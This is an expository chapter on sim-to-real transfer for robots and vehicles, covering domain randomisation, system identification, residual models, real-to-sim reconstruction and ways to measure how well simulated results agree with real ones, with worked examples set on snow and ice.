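The team acknowledges a "lab-to-real gap" because the test had no currents or moving water. A foam board on a floor stops almost as soon as the robot stops pushing it, whereas a floe keeps drifting and may hit others. The errors at 40% may therefore come as much from the foam as from the network, and the test can't show how accurate the predictions would be at sea. The team also proved a limit on how much worse a planned route can be than the best one, but the proof assumes perfect predictions.

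| Test | Vessel | Ice | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUTO-IceNav simulation | Simulated full-size ship | Rigid simulated floes | No splitting ice, wind or waves |
| Ice tank | 1:45 model | Real ice | No published measurements |
| Basin | 1:45 model | Thin plastic | Too little resistance |
| Dry floor | Wheeled robot | Foam boards | No water |

These tests also did not use a ship's own sensors. The simulator supplied exact floe positions, and overhead cameras supplied the map in the physical tests. A ship's sensors would view the ice at a low angle, with some floes hidden behind others. Even with a camera above the basin, de Schaetzen and colleagues found that the software sometimes produced noisy floe outlines. Success in all four tests is therefore no evidence that a planner can cope with a large floe missing from its map.

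## Domain randomisation: training across many varied simulations

A developer who trains a snow vehicle in a single simulation has to choose one value for each physical quantity, such as tyre friction or battery resistance, and the resulting policy may work only near those values. Domain randomisation trains the policy across many simulations whose physics and appearance vary at random, so that real conditions may fall within the range they cover. The developer then has to know only a range that contains each true value.

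### Averaging over many simulations

Let $\xi$ stand for all the simulator's adjustable settings, and let $\nu$ be the distribution from which the developer draws them. Training looks for the policy with the highest average return:

$$\pi_{\text{DR}}=\arg\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim\nu}\left[J_\xi(\pi)\right]$$

Here $J_\xi(\pi)$ is the expected return of policy $\pi$ in a simulation with settings $\xi$. Ordinary training is the special case where $\nu$ contains a single setting. Because the objective is an average, the policy that maximises it can still fail badly in a rare setting, just as a road detector can have a low average error but a high error in the Arctic.

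Developers first used domain randomisation to vary how simulated scenes look. To train a network that interprets images, they minimise its average prediction error over random scenes instead of maximising a return. Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, trained a network to locate an object on a table from one camera image. They gave every simulated surface a random colour, gradient or checkerboard pattern, and varied the lights, the image noise and the clutter on the table. They also varied the simulated camera's position within a box of 10 by 5 by 10 cm. The scenes looked nothing like a real table, but the team expected that, with enough variety in training, a real table would look like another variation to the network.

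The error averaged about 1.5 cm on real photographs and 0.3–0.5 cm in simulation. A robot using the network's estimates picked up the right object in 38 of 40 attempts. Accuracy fell sharply when the team used fewer than 1,000 textures. When they left clutter out of the training scenes, the error on cluttered real tables rose from 1.8 to 7.2 cm, so random colours did not make up for the missing clutter.

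Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017), in *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization*, applied the idea to physics. Their robot arm had to push a puck to a target on a table, and training repeated these steps:

1. Draw a random target and random values for 95 parameters, including the mass of each part of the arm, the damping of each joint, the friction of the puck and the height of the table.
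2. Run the current policy for one episode. Most of the values stay fixed during the episode, but the sensor noise and the time between actions change at every step.
3. Score each step 0 if the puck is close enough to the target and −1 otherwise, then store the run.
4. Adjust the policy on stored runs to raise its expected return. In some of these, replace the target with a place that the puck did reach, so that failed runs also provide examples of success.

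The policy, which had no training on the real arm, then worked about as well there as in simulation. The simulator was fairly crude, and the team reported that the policy could cope with large calibration errors.

### Choosing the ranges by hand or automatically

Many developers still set the ranges by hand. In *Imagine2Real* (2026), for example, a humanoid robot trains with objects weighing 0.05 to 1.5 kg and with random pushes that change its horizontal speed by up to 0.5 metres per second. Ranges get harder to choose as parameters are added, and they can go out of date when the hardware changes.

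Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues at the AI company OpenAI automated the choice of ranges in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019). Each range starts as a single value, which for the physics is based on measurements of the real robot. The algorithm sets one parameter to the upper or lower end of its current range, draws all the others at random, then runs the policy and saves the score. Once it has enough scores for that end, it averages them. It moves the end outwards by a fixed step if the average is above a high threshold, and back in if the average is below a low one.

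The team tested this on two tasks. In the first, the hand had to turn a block to up to 50 random orientations in a row. In the second, it had to carry out the 43 moves of a fixed Rubik's cube scramble, which is as hard as solving the cube. Ordinary software worked out the moves, so the policy only had to execute them. The team ran each policy ten times per task on the real hand.

| Ranges | Block turns, simulated | Block turns, real | Half the cube moves | All the cube moves |
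|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set by hand | 42.5 | 2.7 | 0% | 0% |
| Automatic, equal training time | 40.5 | 13.3 | 0% | 0% |
| Automatic, months of training | 46.7 | 32.0 | 60% | 20% |

The block results are the strongest evidence for automatic widening. With equal training, the hand-set ranges scored slightly better in simulation than automatic widening but produced only about a fifth as many turns on hardware. A high score across randomised simulations therefore predicts hardware performance poorly. The cube results also owe a lot to the scale of training. With equal training, automatic widening averaged only 3.8 moves, compared with 1.8 for hand-set ranges, while the best policy learned from about 13,000 years of simulated experience. That policy also depended on sensors inside the cube to measure the angles of the faces. With cameras alone, its success rates fell to 20% and zero.

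Randomising the simulation's appearance was essential for the camera-based vision network. It cut the network's error in judging the real cube's orientation from about 129 degrees to 7.8, while raising the error in simulation from about 4 degrees to 6.5.

Tiboni, Klink and colleagues (2023), in *Domain Randomization via Entropy Maximization*, turned the widening of ranges into an explicit optimisation problem. Their method, DORAEMON, solves

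$$\max_{\theta,\phi}\;\mathcal{H}(\nu_\phi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad P(\text{success}\mid\pi_\theta,\nu_\phi)\ge\alpha$$

where $\theta$ and $\phi$ are the adjustable numbers that define the policy and the distribution of settings. $\mathcal{H}$ is the entropy of that distribution, which is highest when all settings are equally likely, and $\alpha$ is the lowest acceptable success rate. After each batch of training runs, the method updates the policy and then looks for a more varied distribution close to the current one. It estimates the success rate there from the runs it already has, by giving more weight to settings that would become more common. If the success rate has fallen below $\alpha$, the method first retreats to a distribution with more successes.

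Tiboni and colleagues illustrate this with a cart that has to hold its position on a slope. If its motor can push with a force of at most half the cart's weight, the cart can hold on slopes of up to 30 degrees but not on steeper ones. With $\alpha=0.5$, the value used in their experiments, the method could spread the slopes evenly from −60 to 60 degrees, because the cart would succeed on half of them. The policy would then have practised on the whole feasible range, but also on many slopes where it could not succeed. The 50% success rate is a training target, not a measure of whether the cart is safe on any particular slope.

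The team also trained a robot arm to push a box without giving it the box's centre of mass, and randomised 17 parameters during training. The table compares the arm's success over the full range in simulation with its success in 30 real runs.

| Method | Simulation | Real arm |
|---|---|---|
| No randomisation | 15% | 13% |
| Full range from the start | 0.02% | 0% |
| Akkaya and colleagues' widening | 30% | 27% |
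| LSDR, which adapts to a given target range | 38% | 47% |
| DORAEMON | 67% | 60% |

Full randomisation from the start did worse than none, and all ten policies trained that way failed to learn anything useful. This is good evidence for starting with narrow ranges. DORAEMON's lead over LSDR on the real arm is less certain, at 18 successes to 14. DORAEMON also increases variety for its own sake, whereas a developer preparing for an Arctic winter cares more about low friction than high. Tiboni and colleagues suggest that keeping the distribution near known conditions may help.

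### The cost of one cautious policy

Even successful training has a price if the right behaviour differs from one setting to another. Suppose a vehicle can see 20 metres ahead and must be able to stop within that distance. If it brakes instantly, its braking distance is $v^2/(2\mu g)$, where $v$ is its speed, $\mu$ the coefficient of friction and $g$ the acceleration due to gravity. The highest safe speed for a viewing distance $d$ is therefore

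$$v_{\max}=\sqrt{2\mu g d}$$

With $\mu=0.7$, a plausible value for dry road, this speed is 16.6 metres per second, or about 60 km/h. With $\mu=0.1$, for ice, it is 6.3 metres per second, or about 23 km/h. A vehicle braking on ice from the higher speed is still moving at 15.3 metres per second after 20 metres.

If the vehicle cannot tell the two surfaces apart, it has to drive at 6.3 metres per second everywhere to be safe on both. A 10-kilometre trip on the dry surface then takes 27 minutes instead of 10.

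The training objective doesn't guarantee even this caution. Suppose 5% of the training runs are on ice, every run includes an obstacle, and the reward is the vehicle's speed in metres per second minus a penalty for a collision. The fast policy averages 16.6 minus 5% of the penalty, while the slow one averages 6.3. Training selects the fast policy unless the penalty exceeds about 206. If half the runs are on ice, a penalty of 21 is enough. Developers who add ice to the range therefore have to decide how often it occurs and how large to make the collision penalty.

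Builders of agile robots face the same trade-off. *ZEST* (2026), a method for teaching robots athletic movements in simulation, varies friction, adds sensor noise and random pushes, and changes the masses of the robot's parts only slightly. According to the paper, too much variation can make a policy overly conservative or aggressive.

### Inferring the conditions from recent motion

A vehicle can drive fast on dry road and slowly on ice if it can tell which surface it is on. It can test the surface by braking briefly with a target deceleration of 2 m/s². It will reach that target on dry road, but only about 1 m/s² on ice with $\mu=0.1$. Half a second of braking slows the vehicle by at most 1 m/s and clearly distinguishes the two surfaces.

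A policy can make this inference in two ways. In an explicit design, one network estimates physical parameters from recent states and actions, $\hat\xi_t=f(s_t,a_{t-1},s_{t-1},\ldots)$, and a policy chooses its action from the current state and $\hat\xi_t$. The developers must decide in advance which parameters to estimate. Peng and colleagues instead used a recurrent network, which carries a memory from one step to the next and learns to retain whatever helps the policy act. In simulation, a second network that evaluated the policy's actions also received the true parameter values, but the policy never did, so it could run on the real arm without them.

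Rapid motor adaptation, described by Aljalbout and colleagues, falls between the two. It trains an encoder on the simulator's true values to summarise the current conditions in a learned code, and the policy adapts its actions to that code. The code need not correspond to friction or any other named quantity.

Akkaya and colleagues tested whether their policy inferred anything. In 10,000 simulated trials, the hand took about 5.6 seconds to flip the cube the first time and about 4 seconds for later flips. When the team wiped the policy's memory mid-trial, the flips slowed and then sped up again. The team also trained a small network to predict the cube's properties from the policy's memory. After the hand had handled the cube for a few seconds, the network correctly predicted whether the cube was larger or smaller than average more than 80% of the time. Its accuracy for mass was only 50–60%,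 little better than guessing, perhaps because mass mattered less to the task.

Some evidence from real hardware also supports this. Tiboni and colleagues report that their robot arm touched the box lightly, which revealed the shifted centre of mass, then promptly moved its gripper to compensate.

On patchy ice, a vehicle's recent motion reveals only the surface it has already crossed. Suppose the vehicle is driving at 16.6 metres per second on dry road when an obstacle appears 20 metres ahead, and the last 10 metres are ice. It slows to 11.7 metres per second by the edge of the ice and hits the obstacle at 10.8. Its motion on the dry road could give no sign of the ice, so it would have needed a camera that recognised the ice or a rule to slow down whenever the temperature makes ice likely.

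Training can also make a policy rely too heavily on its early estimates. If friction stays fixed throughout every training episode, the policy doesn't learn to update its estimate when friction changes. When Akkaya and colleagues disabled a joint of the simulated hand partway through a trial, the policy adapted but did not quite match its performance in trials where the joint was broken from the start. They suggest that its memory may have "locked in" earlier information, or that it had less time to learn about the fault. Developers of a snow vehicle can reduce the risk by varying friction within episodes as well as between them.

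### What theory guarantees

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer*, proved when this kind of training can succeed without real data. They measure how far the policy falls short of the best possible policy for the real environment:

$$\text{Gap}(\pi)=J_{\text{real}}(\pi^*_{\text{real}})-J_{\text{real}}(\pi)$$

Unlike the performance gap, this measure is large for a robot that never leaves the depot.

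Suppose the developers train on $M$ different simulations, all equally likely, and one of them matches reality exactly. If a run lasts $H$ steps and training finds the best policy with memory, then

$$\text{Gap}(\pi_{\text{DR}})=O\left(D\sqrt{M^3H\log(MH)}\right)$$

where $D$ limits how many steps, on average, the machine needs to get from any state to any other. Ignoring the logarithm, a run four times as long has at most twice the total loss, so the loss per step halves. The policy spends some time working out which simulation it is in and then acts accordingly.

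The proof constructs a simpler policy that learns as it goes and has a gap of at most $C$ in every simulation. The randomised policy has the best average return, so its average gap is also at most $C$, and its $M$ gaps add up to at most $MC$. No gap can be negative, so the gap in the simulation that matches reality is at most $MC$. Chen and colleagues also proved that in the worst case every policy has a gap that grows with the square root of $H$. If every pair of simulations differs clearly in at least one situation, the gap grows far more slowly, roughly with the cube of $\log H$.

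Several of these assumptions are harder to satisfy in the Arctic. The limit $D$ requires that the machine can recover from any state, but a vehicle that has fallen through the ice can't return to the road. Testing the friction by trial and error is a good strategy only if the vehicle can survive its errors. Without the recovery condition, the gap can grow in proportion to $H$, which is as bad as possible.

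With continuous settings such as friction, the bound also gets worse as training becomes less likely to draw settings close to the real ones. If "close" means that each of 17 parameters falls within the correct half of its range, only one draw in 131,072 qualifies, and the main term of the bound is 131,072 times as large as it would be if every draw did. Peng and colleagues succeeded with 95 parameters, so this calculation is far too pessimistic for some tasks, presumably because many of the parameters hardly affect the result. *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies for the Swing-Up and Stabilization* (2026) says that all the bounds its authors know of rely on a finite set of possible actions, whereas most robots can vary a motor command continuously. The theory explains why memory and variety help, but it cannot be used to certify a particular vehicle.

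### Recent evidence from real robots

Randomisation is now routine when training robots in simulation. Aljalbout and colleagues list champion-level drone racing and four-legged walking among its successes. These systems also used careful measurements, good controllers and a lot of computing, so we can't tell from their success how much randomisation contributed.

*Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation* (2026) measures the separate effects of different kinds of variation on robot arms controlled by vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and written instructions into movements. The team varied the background, lighting, clutter, table height and camera position, and measured success on real robots without further training. Varying table height and camera position helped most, and varying all five factors together worked best. For a vehicle in snow, this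 suggests that varying ground height and camera tilt may help as much as varying the snow's colour, although a robot arm at a table is a distant comparison.

The same study found that changing the randomised factors at every frame worked better than changing them once per episode. This is plausible for appearance, because it keeps a policy from depending on a particular background. But if friction took a completely new value at every step, a policy would have no pattern from which to infer it. A realistic simulation would keep friction steady over a stretch of ground and change it at the edge of the ice.

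There is also evidence that randomisation alone is not enough. *What Transfers in Robot Learning* (2026) describes work from 2018 in which varying the simulated physics did not by itself make a four-legged robot's policy work on the real machine. The developers first had to improve the simulated motors, and then randomised only what remained uncertain. Akkaya and colleagues likewise found that calibrating their simulated hand against the real one improved performance significantly.

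### Effects missing from every simulation

Randomisation varies only the parameters that someone thought to include. If a simulator treats the ground as rigid, a developer can set its friction to any value from 0.05 to 1 and a robot's foot will still never sink. A real environment with soft ground is therefore outside the set of simulations, and Chen and colleagues' guarantee does not apply to it.

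To allow for a cold battery, developers might randomise motor strength by 20% in each run. The policy would learn to handle strong and weak motors, but it wouldn't learn that a real battery's voltage falls further when the policy demands more current. To train for that, the developers have to add the battery's internal resistance to the simulator before they can vary it to cover uncertainty about its value.

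Developers can partly compensate for physical effects they have not modelled by adding generic random disturbances to the simulation. Akkaya and colleagues used random neural networks to disturb their simulated hand. They then put a rubber glove on the real hand, tied some of its fingers together and poked the cube with a toy giraffe. The policy had not trained on any of these, but it still managed several moves in each case. The team did not measure how much worse it performed. The four-legged robot that trained on rigid steps also coped with a condition missing from its training when it walked through snow.

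Such substitutes work best when they resemble the effect the simulation leaves out. The random forces in *Imagine2Real* last 0.1 to 0.2 seconds, which could stand in for a gust or a knock. Ice on a wing builds up over minutes and reduces lift the whole time, so a policy that recovers well from short pushes may still let the aircraft stall.

Training can also miss combinations of conditions, even if every parameter has a wide enough range. Akkaya and colleagues drew each parameter independently, as did Tiboni and colleagues. In an Arctic winter, cold may stiffen the joints, weaken the battery, harden the tyres and make the ground slippery all at once. If each effect falls in the worst tenth of its range in one run out of ten, independent draws produce all four together only once in 10,000 runs. That is too rare to have much influence on average performance across runs, though the combination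 could be normal on a January night. A simple remedy is to draw the temperature first and derive the other settings from it, but this requires knowing how each depends on temperature.

### Many crude simulators or one precise one

Developers can add missing effects by building a more precise simulator, but detailed physics takes longer to run, so the policy gets less practice for the same computing time. DARPA, the US defence department's research agency, is pursuing the opposite approach in its TIAMAT programme. DARPA's *A New Take on Modeling & Simulation for Improved Autonomy* (2023) reports that training military machines in high-fidelity simulation can take months or years. The resulting systems are still brittle in unfamiliar surroundings. DSIAC, a US defence information centre, gives the example of a drone that moves from a dense city to a coast, where the scene is completely different.

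DARPA hypothesises that training an AI agent across many different low-fidelity simulators could cut the time needed to transfer it to a new setting from weeks or months to a single day. Its programme manager, Alvaro Velasquez, argues that an agent trained in very detailed simulations adapts too closely to their physics, which the real world never matches exactly. Low-fidelity simulators produce more data and more variety, which should help the agent learn general rules rather than memorise details.

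Noorani, Serlin and colleagues set out the idea in more detail in *From Abstraction to Reality* (2025). They criticise domain randomisation and several other methods for assuming that the gap between simulation and reality is small. In their approach, the machine learns mainly from varied crude simulators, with a limited amount of precise simulation. The simulators are connected by shared meaning, such as the fact that doors of every design provide access. After transfer, real experience feeds back into the simulators.

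Training on several simulators can be seen as domain randomisation in which the simulator is one more setting to vary. This helps because different simulators have different flaws. A policy that exploits a flaw in how one simulator handles contact will do badly in a simulator without that flaw. Varying the friction within a single simulator wouldn't expose the problem.

Tobin, Peng and their colleagues succeeded with crude simulators, which supports this approach, but their tasks involved objects on a table. Four-legged robots needed better motor models, which counts against it. Variety also doesn't help with anything that all the simulators leave out. If five simulators all treat snow as a hard white surface, a policy can do well in all five and still get stuck in a drift.

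The argument is more convincing for planning than for control, a distinction Noorani and colleagues make. A rule such as "go around open water" can hold in a crude grid world as well as on real sea ice, but how hard to brake on that ice depends on physical details that a grid world leaves out. It would be sensible to learn route choices in many crude simulators and reserve the precise ones for grip, sinking and icing.

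DARPA planned two 18-month phases, the first for transfer between simulators and the second for transfer to real machines. In one competition, a robot dog has to adapt to unfamiliar surroundings. The first round is simulated, and teams get an hour to explore the surroundings. Another competition uses autonomous racing cars. Noorani and colleagues give grass, sand, mud and concrete as example terrains, so good results on these would still leave snow and ice untested.

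## Fitting the simulator to measurements from the field

A developer who can drive the real machine for a few minutes can measure how it responds to commands instead of guessing a range. System identification uses these measurements to adjust the simulator's physical parameters. A residual model adds a learned correction to the simulator's equations. Real-to-sim reconstruction builds the simulated scene from images or scans of a real place.

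### System identification

System identification needs a simulator with adjustable parameters and recordings of real runs, including each command and the state before and after it. Shin, Anilkumar and colleagues (2026), in *Informationally Decoupled Trajectory Design for Sim-to-Real System Identification*, write the task as

$$\hat\theta=\arg\min_{\theta}\sum_t\left\lVert f(s_t,a_t;\theta)-s_{t+1}\right\rVert^2$$

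where $f(s_t,a_t;\theta)$ is the next state that the simulator predicts with parameters $\theta$, and $s_{t+1}$ is the measured one. The output is the set of parameter values with the smallest total error.

As a made-up example, suppose a tracked vehicle drives straight at three commanded speeds, first on gravel and then on packed snow.

| Commanded speed | Measured on gravel | Measured on snow |
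|---|---|---|
| 1 m/s | 0.96 m/s | 0.80 m/s |
| 2 m/s | 1.88 m/s | 1.50 m/s |
| 3 m/s | 2.86 m/s | 2.10 m/s |

The simulator assumes a constant slip ratio $s$, so a command $u$ produces a speed of $(1-s)u$. The squared error is smallest when

$$1-\hat s=\frac{\sum u_i v_i}{\sum u_i^2}$$

where $v_i$ is the measured speed. This gives $13.30/14=0.95$ on gravel and $10.10/14=0.72$ on snow, or slip of 5% and 28%. With the gravel value, a simulated vehicle commanded to drive at 3 m/s covers 28.5 metres in ten seconds. The real one covers 21 metres on snow.

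The snow fit also has an error that no value of $s$ can remove. Measured slip rises from 20% at 1 m/s to 30% at 3 m/s, so a constant ratio predicts too little speed at the low end and too much at the high end. At a command of 4 m/s, the fit predicts 2.9 m/s, but the real speed would be 2.6 m/s if slip kept rising at the same rate. Developers can find such errors only by testing the fit on runs they left out of it, preferably at other speeds.

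Most robots have too many parameters to fit with a simple formula, so developers search for suitable values by trial and error. *Towards bridging the gap* (2025) describes a search for legged robots with about 49 unknowns, including the inertia, damping and friction of each joint and a delay in the commands. The team held each robot's body in the air and recorded its joint movements. It then replayed the same joint targets in 4,096 parallel simulations with different parameters, and an evolutionary search generated new parameter sets from those that best matched the recordings. The feet never touched the ground, so the fit provides no information about ground friction or snow.

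A good fit can take very little driving if the commands are varied enough. In *DRIVE*, Baril, Deschênes and colleagues (2023) had wheeled and tracked robots hold random combinations of left and right wheel speeds for six seconds each. Human drivers mostly drive forward, so their data leave out much of what a robot can do. With random commands, the slip model needed 46 seconds of data, about a quarter as much as the shortest human-driven procedure. However, the model reached its limit on a resurfaced ice rink, where slip was extreme.

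### Several answers that fit equally well

Parameters are identifiable if only one set of values fits the data. Suppose snow resists a vehicle with a force of $a+bv$, where $v$ is the vehicle's speed, and every test run is at 2 m/s. The measured resistance is 100 newtons. The values $a=60$ and $b=20$ fit, but so do $a=80$ and $b=10$. At 4 m/s, the first pair predicts 140 newtons and the second 120. Adding a run at another speed would determine $a$ and $b$, which more runs at 2 m/s could not do.

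Shin and colleagues measure how well a set of runs separates the parameters. For two parameters, the share of the information about one that remains when the other is also unknown is

$$1-\frac{F_{ab}^2}{F_{aa}F_{bb}}$$

$F$ is the Fisher information, which measures how strongly the predictions depend on each parameter. In the snow example, raising $a$ by one unit raises the predicted force by 1, and raising $b$ by one unit raises it by $v$. With equal noise in every run, $F_{aa}$ is therefore proportional to the number of runs, $F_{bb}$ to $\sum v^2$, and $F_{ab}$ to $\sum v$. The share is zero if every run is at 2 m/s, 0.2 if half the runs are at 1 m/s and half at 3 m/s, and 0.36 if half are at 0.5 m/s and half at 3.5 m/s.

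Shin and colleagues tested the effect on a simulated damped mass, fitting its parameters once to recordings from a steady push and once to recordings from a push that alternated between strong and weak. Both fits reproduced their own recordings almost to within the noise, but the fit from the steady push had the wrong parameters and predicted a new run much less accurately. A close match to the fitted recordings is therefore weak evidence that the parameters are right.

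The team then designed robot motions in which every parameter has a distinct effect at some point. For a simulated four-legged robot with 50 unknown parameters, the average error was 7.3% of the search range, compared with 10.3% for the best earlier method of designing motions. The robot fell 0.7% of the time with a policy trained in the fitted simulator, compared with 22% with a policy trained using the simulator's original values. Fitting to ordinary walking cut the rate to 2.6%, so most of the benefit came from fitting itself. On a real humanoid robot, the designed motions reduced prediction error by 14.4% and ordinary motions reduced it by 11.9%, and the team reports only limited improvement in control.

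Some parameters can't be estimated separately, whatever motion the robot makes. If a joint's inertia, damping and controller gains all double, it moves exactly as before, so *Towards bridging the gap* treated the gains as known. Developers can find other weak estimates by repeating the measurement. *Reproducible Dynamic Parameter Identification for a Low-Cost Robot Arm* (2026) repeated identical motions up to 26 days apart. A parameter whose estimate was 98 times its standard error came out within 0.9% each time, while one at 1.7 times its standard error did not reproduce at all. Repetition can't reveal an error that all the runs share, such as a torque reading that is always 5% too high.

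### Why a fit on one surface may fail on another

A recording contains information only about forces that affected the motion. If a vehicle brakes at 3 m/s² on gravel without sliding, the coefficient of friction must be at least 0.31. Values of 0.4 and 0.8 fit the run equally well, and neither can be used to predict friction on ice.

Baril, Grondin and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluation of Skid-Steering Kinematic Models for Subarctic Environments*, fitted the same 590 kg wheeled robot on concrete and on snow. It steers by turning its left and right wheels at different speeds, $v_L$ and $v_R$. In their simplest fitted model, the forward speed $v$ and turning rate $\omega$ are

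$$v=\alpha\,\frac{v_L+v_R}{2},\qquad \omega=\alpha\,\frac{v_R-v_L}{\hat b}$$

where $\alpha$ is the share of wheel speed that becomes motion. The "virtual width" $\hat b$ is larger than the robot's real width because the wheels must skid sideways in a turn. The fit gave $\alpha=0.94$ and $\hat b=4.46$ metres on concrete, and $\alpha=0.86$ and $\hat b=3.08$ metres on snow. For the same wheel speeds, the robot therefore drives about 9% slower on snow but turns about a third faster. A controller with the concrete values that planned a 90-degree turn would turn the robot by about 119 degrees.

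Sometimes the equations have to change as well. In *Inertial Steering and Motion Prediction of Tracked Vehicles on Low-Adherence Surfaces*, Turgeon-Roy, Ounally and colleagues (2026) drove a tracked vehicle with a trailer for 3.4 km on grass (coefficient of friction 0.6) and 1.5 km on ice (0.1). A simple model without slip predicted position better on grass, while a model with forces and inertia did better on ice. Even the better model's position error on ice stayed below 5 metres for no longer than five seconds. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the effect of ice, because the rink was small and the vehicle turned more often and at a higher average speed there.

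In *DRIVE Through the Unpredictability*, Samson, Larrivée-Hardy and colleagues (2025) found similar slip for a 470 kg robot on asphalt, grass, gravel and sand. Ice was the exception. After six seconds on it, the robot had reached at most 2.5 m/s, despite commands of up to 4 m/s. A fit from asphalt may therefore be adequate on gravel, but the study did not include snow. The team also notes that the pressure in the robot's soft tyres changes with temperature, which changes the effective radius of the wheels. A fit made in summer could therefore be slightly wrong in winter, even on bare asphalt.

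### Residual models

If the equations themselves are wrong, developers can learn the remaining error. They start the simulator from each recorded state, apply the recorded command, and subtract the predicted next state from the measured one. They then train a model $g_\phi$ to predict this difference and add its output to every simulated step. *Sim-to-Real Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion* (2025) describes this method for two-legged robots. In the notation used above, the corrected prediction of the next state is

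$$\hat s_{t+1}=f(s_t,a_t;\hat\theta)+g_\phi(s_t,a_t)$$

For the tracked vehicle on snow, the correction would be about +0.08 m/s at a command of 1 m/s, +0.06 at 2 m/s and −0.06 at 3 m/s. The developers then retrain the policy in the corrected simulator. Aljalbout and colleagues also describe methods that alter the commands given to the simulator so that the simulated robot moves like the real one.

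The best-known success is Swift, a racing drone from the University of Zurich and Intel, described in *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023). The team fitted a simulator to flight data, including the aerodynamic forces on the drone and the drop in battery voltage under load. They then trained a first policy in the simulator in 50 minutes on one workstation. Next, the drone flew the real course three times, for about 50 seconds in all, while external cameras recorded its true position.

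The team built two residual models from these flights. The first described errors in the drone's estimate of its own position, speed and attitude. These errors varied randomly between flights, so the team used Gaussian processes, which can generate many plausible patterns of drift. The second model corrected the drone's acceleration. Errors in acceleration were largely repeatable, so for each simulated state the model used the five most similar moments among 800 to 1,000 recorded ones. The team then trained the policy further in the corrected simulator, for a fifth as many steps as in the original training.

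Swift raced three human champions on a 75-metre course with seven gates. It won 5 of 9 races against Alex Vanover, 4 of 7 against Thomas Bitmatta and 6 of 9 against Marvin Schaepper. It also set the fastest race time, half a second faster than the best human time. It lost four races after colliding with the opponent, four after colliding with a gate, and two because it was slower.

Kaufmann and colleagues did not randomise the drone's dynamics when they trained Swift, their champion-level racing system, although Aljalbout and colleagues count champion-level drone racing among the successes of domain randomisation. In the Swift team's simulated tests, a policy trained with domain randomisation and no real flight data could not finish a lap once the simulation had realistic aerodynamics or sensing errors. The competing methods completed more of the course when the team gave them its model of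 sensing errors, but only Swift finished it reliably.

The residual models were specific to that drone and course. Kaufmann and colleagues warn that Swift can fail if the lighting changes the appearance of the course. The acceleration model has a similar weakness, because it uses the five nearest recorded moments however different they are from the current one. A simulated drone with ice on its propellers would still get corrections recorded with clean propellers. A later racing drone, described in *SkyDreamer* (2025), can adapt to one such change, a draining battery, by estimating its maximum motor speed and adjusting its path in flight.

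Fitting a simulator to a humanoid robot takes more care because the robot's feet touch the ground. *Contact-UAN* (2026) describes a correction learned from 6.5 minutes of real walking. The correction leaves the simulator's physics unchanged and adjusts only the commands to the joints' actuators. If a simulated foot is too high or too low by about a millimetre, the force on it can change substantially. The team therefore had to match the simulated foot's position to the measured contact before calculating the remaining error. Otherwise, the model could have learned to compensate for errors in foot position instead of errors in how the simulator models the motors.

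This one correction improved transfer in several behaviours that depend on force and impact. It might remain useful on other ground because it applies only to the actuators, whereas a correction to the whole body's motion would include the effects of the laboratory floor. The actuator correction would probably need new data in the cold, when the grease in the joints thickens. *World Translation* (2026) points out that residual methods assume past observations are enough to infer whatever the simulator leaves out. This assumption fails when fresh snow covers a crust of ice, because the robot has no observations of the ice until it steps on it.

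### Real-to-sim reconstruction

Reconstruction starts with photographs, video or laser scans of a real place. Software estimates the shape of the surfaces and their appearance from every angle. One common technique, Gaussian splatting, represents the scene as many small, soft-edged patches of colour and adjusts them until the rendered views match the photographs. *PolaRiS* (2025) uses a version with flat discs, which reproduces the geometry better than other versions. The developers then add what the images don't show, such as mass, friction and how doors open. They can then train or test a policy in this copy of the place.

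This method fails mainly because of missing physics. *Scalable Real2Sim* (2025) calculates each object's mass and inertia from the extra torque on a robot arm's joints when the arm picks it up, but leaves friction and other contact properties to future work. A scan of a snowfield likewise records its surface but not whether the snow will hold a vehicle.

Recent indoor results are good. *DREAM* (2026) compares three policies for a robot arm on two tasks, both in reality and in a simulated reconstruction. The simulated success rates were mostly 7 to 14 percentage points too low, but they ranked the policies correctly on both tasks, with correlations of 0.98 and 0.99. With only three policies, however, a random ranking would be correct one time in six on each task.

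### How to measure agreement

The cheapest test needs no new real runs. Developers replay the recorded commands in the simulator and calculate the replay error, which Aljalbout and colleagues define as

$$\mathcal{E}_{\text{replay}}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left\lVert s_t^{\text{sim}}-s_t^{\text{real}}\right\rVert^2$$

for a run of $T$ steps. Unlike the one-step error in system identification, it lets mistakes build up. If the simulated vehicle is 0.1 m/s too fast, it is a metre ahead after ten seconds. A running policy might correct that drift, so a large replay error doesn't always mean that the policy will fail. The test also covers only the places and speeds in the recording.

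To check whether simulated scores predict real ones, developers run several policies in both settings and calculate the correlation:

$$r=\frac{\sum_i(x_i-\bar x)(y_i-\bar y)}{\sqrt{\sum_i(x_i-\bar x)^2\,\sum_i(y_i-\bar y)^2}}$$

Here $x_i$ and $y_i$ are the simulated and real success rates of policy $i$, and $\bar x$ and $\bar y$ are their averages. *SimFoundry* (2026) shows that the performance gap can be large even when the correlation is high. Three policies stacked dishes with real success rates of 100%, 100% and 40%. Their simulated rates were 34%, 64% and 0%, yet the correlation was 0.88. The simulated rates of the first two policies also differed by 30 points, although neither policy failed in reality.

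Developers who only want to choose the best policy can use the mean maximum rank violation. For each policy, they find the others that the simulator puts in the wrong order relative to it, and take the largest difference in real success rate. They average these differences over all the policies. Suppose three policies have real success rates of 80%, 70% and 40%, and the simulator swaps the first two. The differences are 10, 10 and 0 points, which average 6.7. A score of zero means that the simulator never misorders two policies whose real success rates differ. The dish-stacking test scored zero despite its large gaps.

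*Genie Sim Benchmark* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.97 between simulated and real scores across 22 combinations of robot and task, with an average difference of 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. Most of the tasks had their own policy, so the correlation mainly shows that tasks that were hard in reality were also hard in simulation, not that the simulator can pick the better of two policies for the same task. For 14 of the combinations, the team compared scores before and after system identification. The average difference fell by 20%, from 0.055 to 0.044. The gap between simulated and real scores shrank in eight combinations, stayed the same in five and grew in one.

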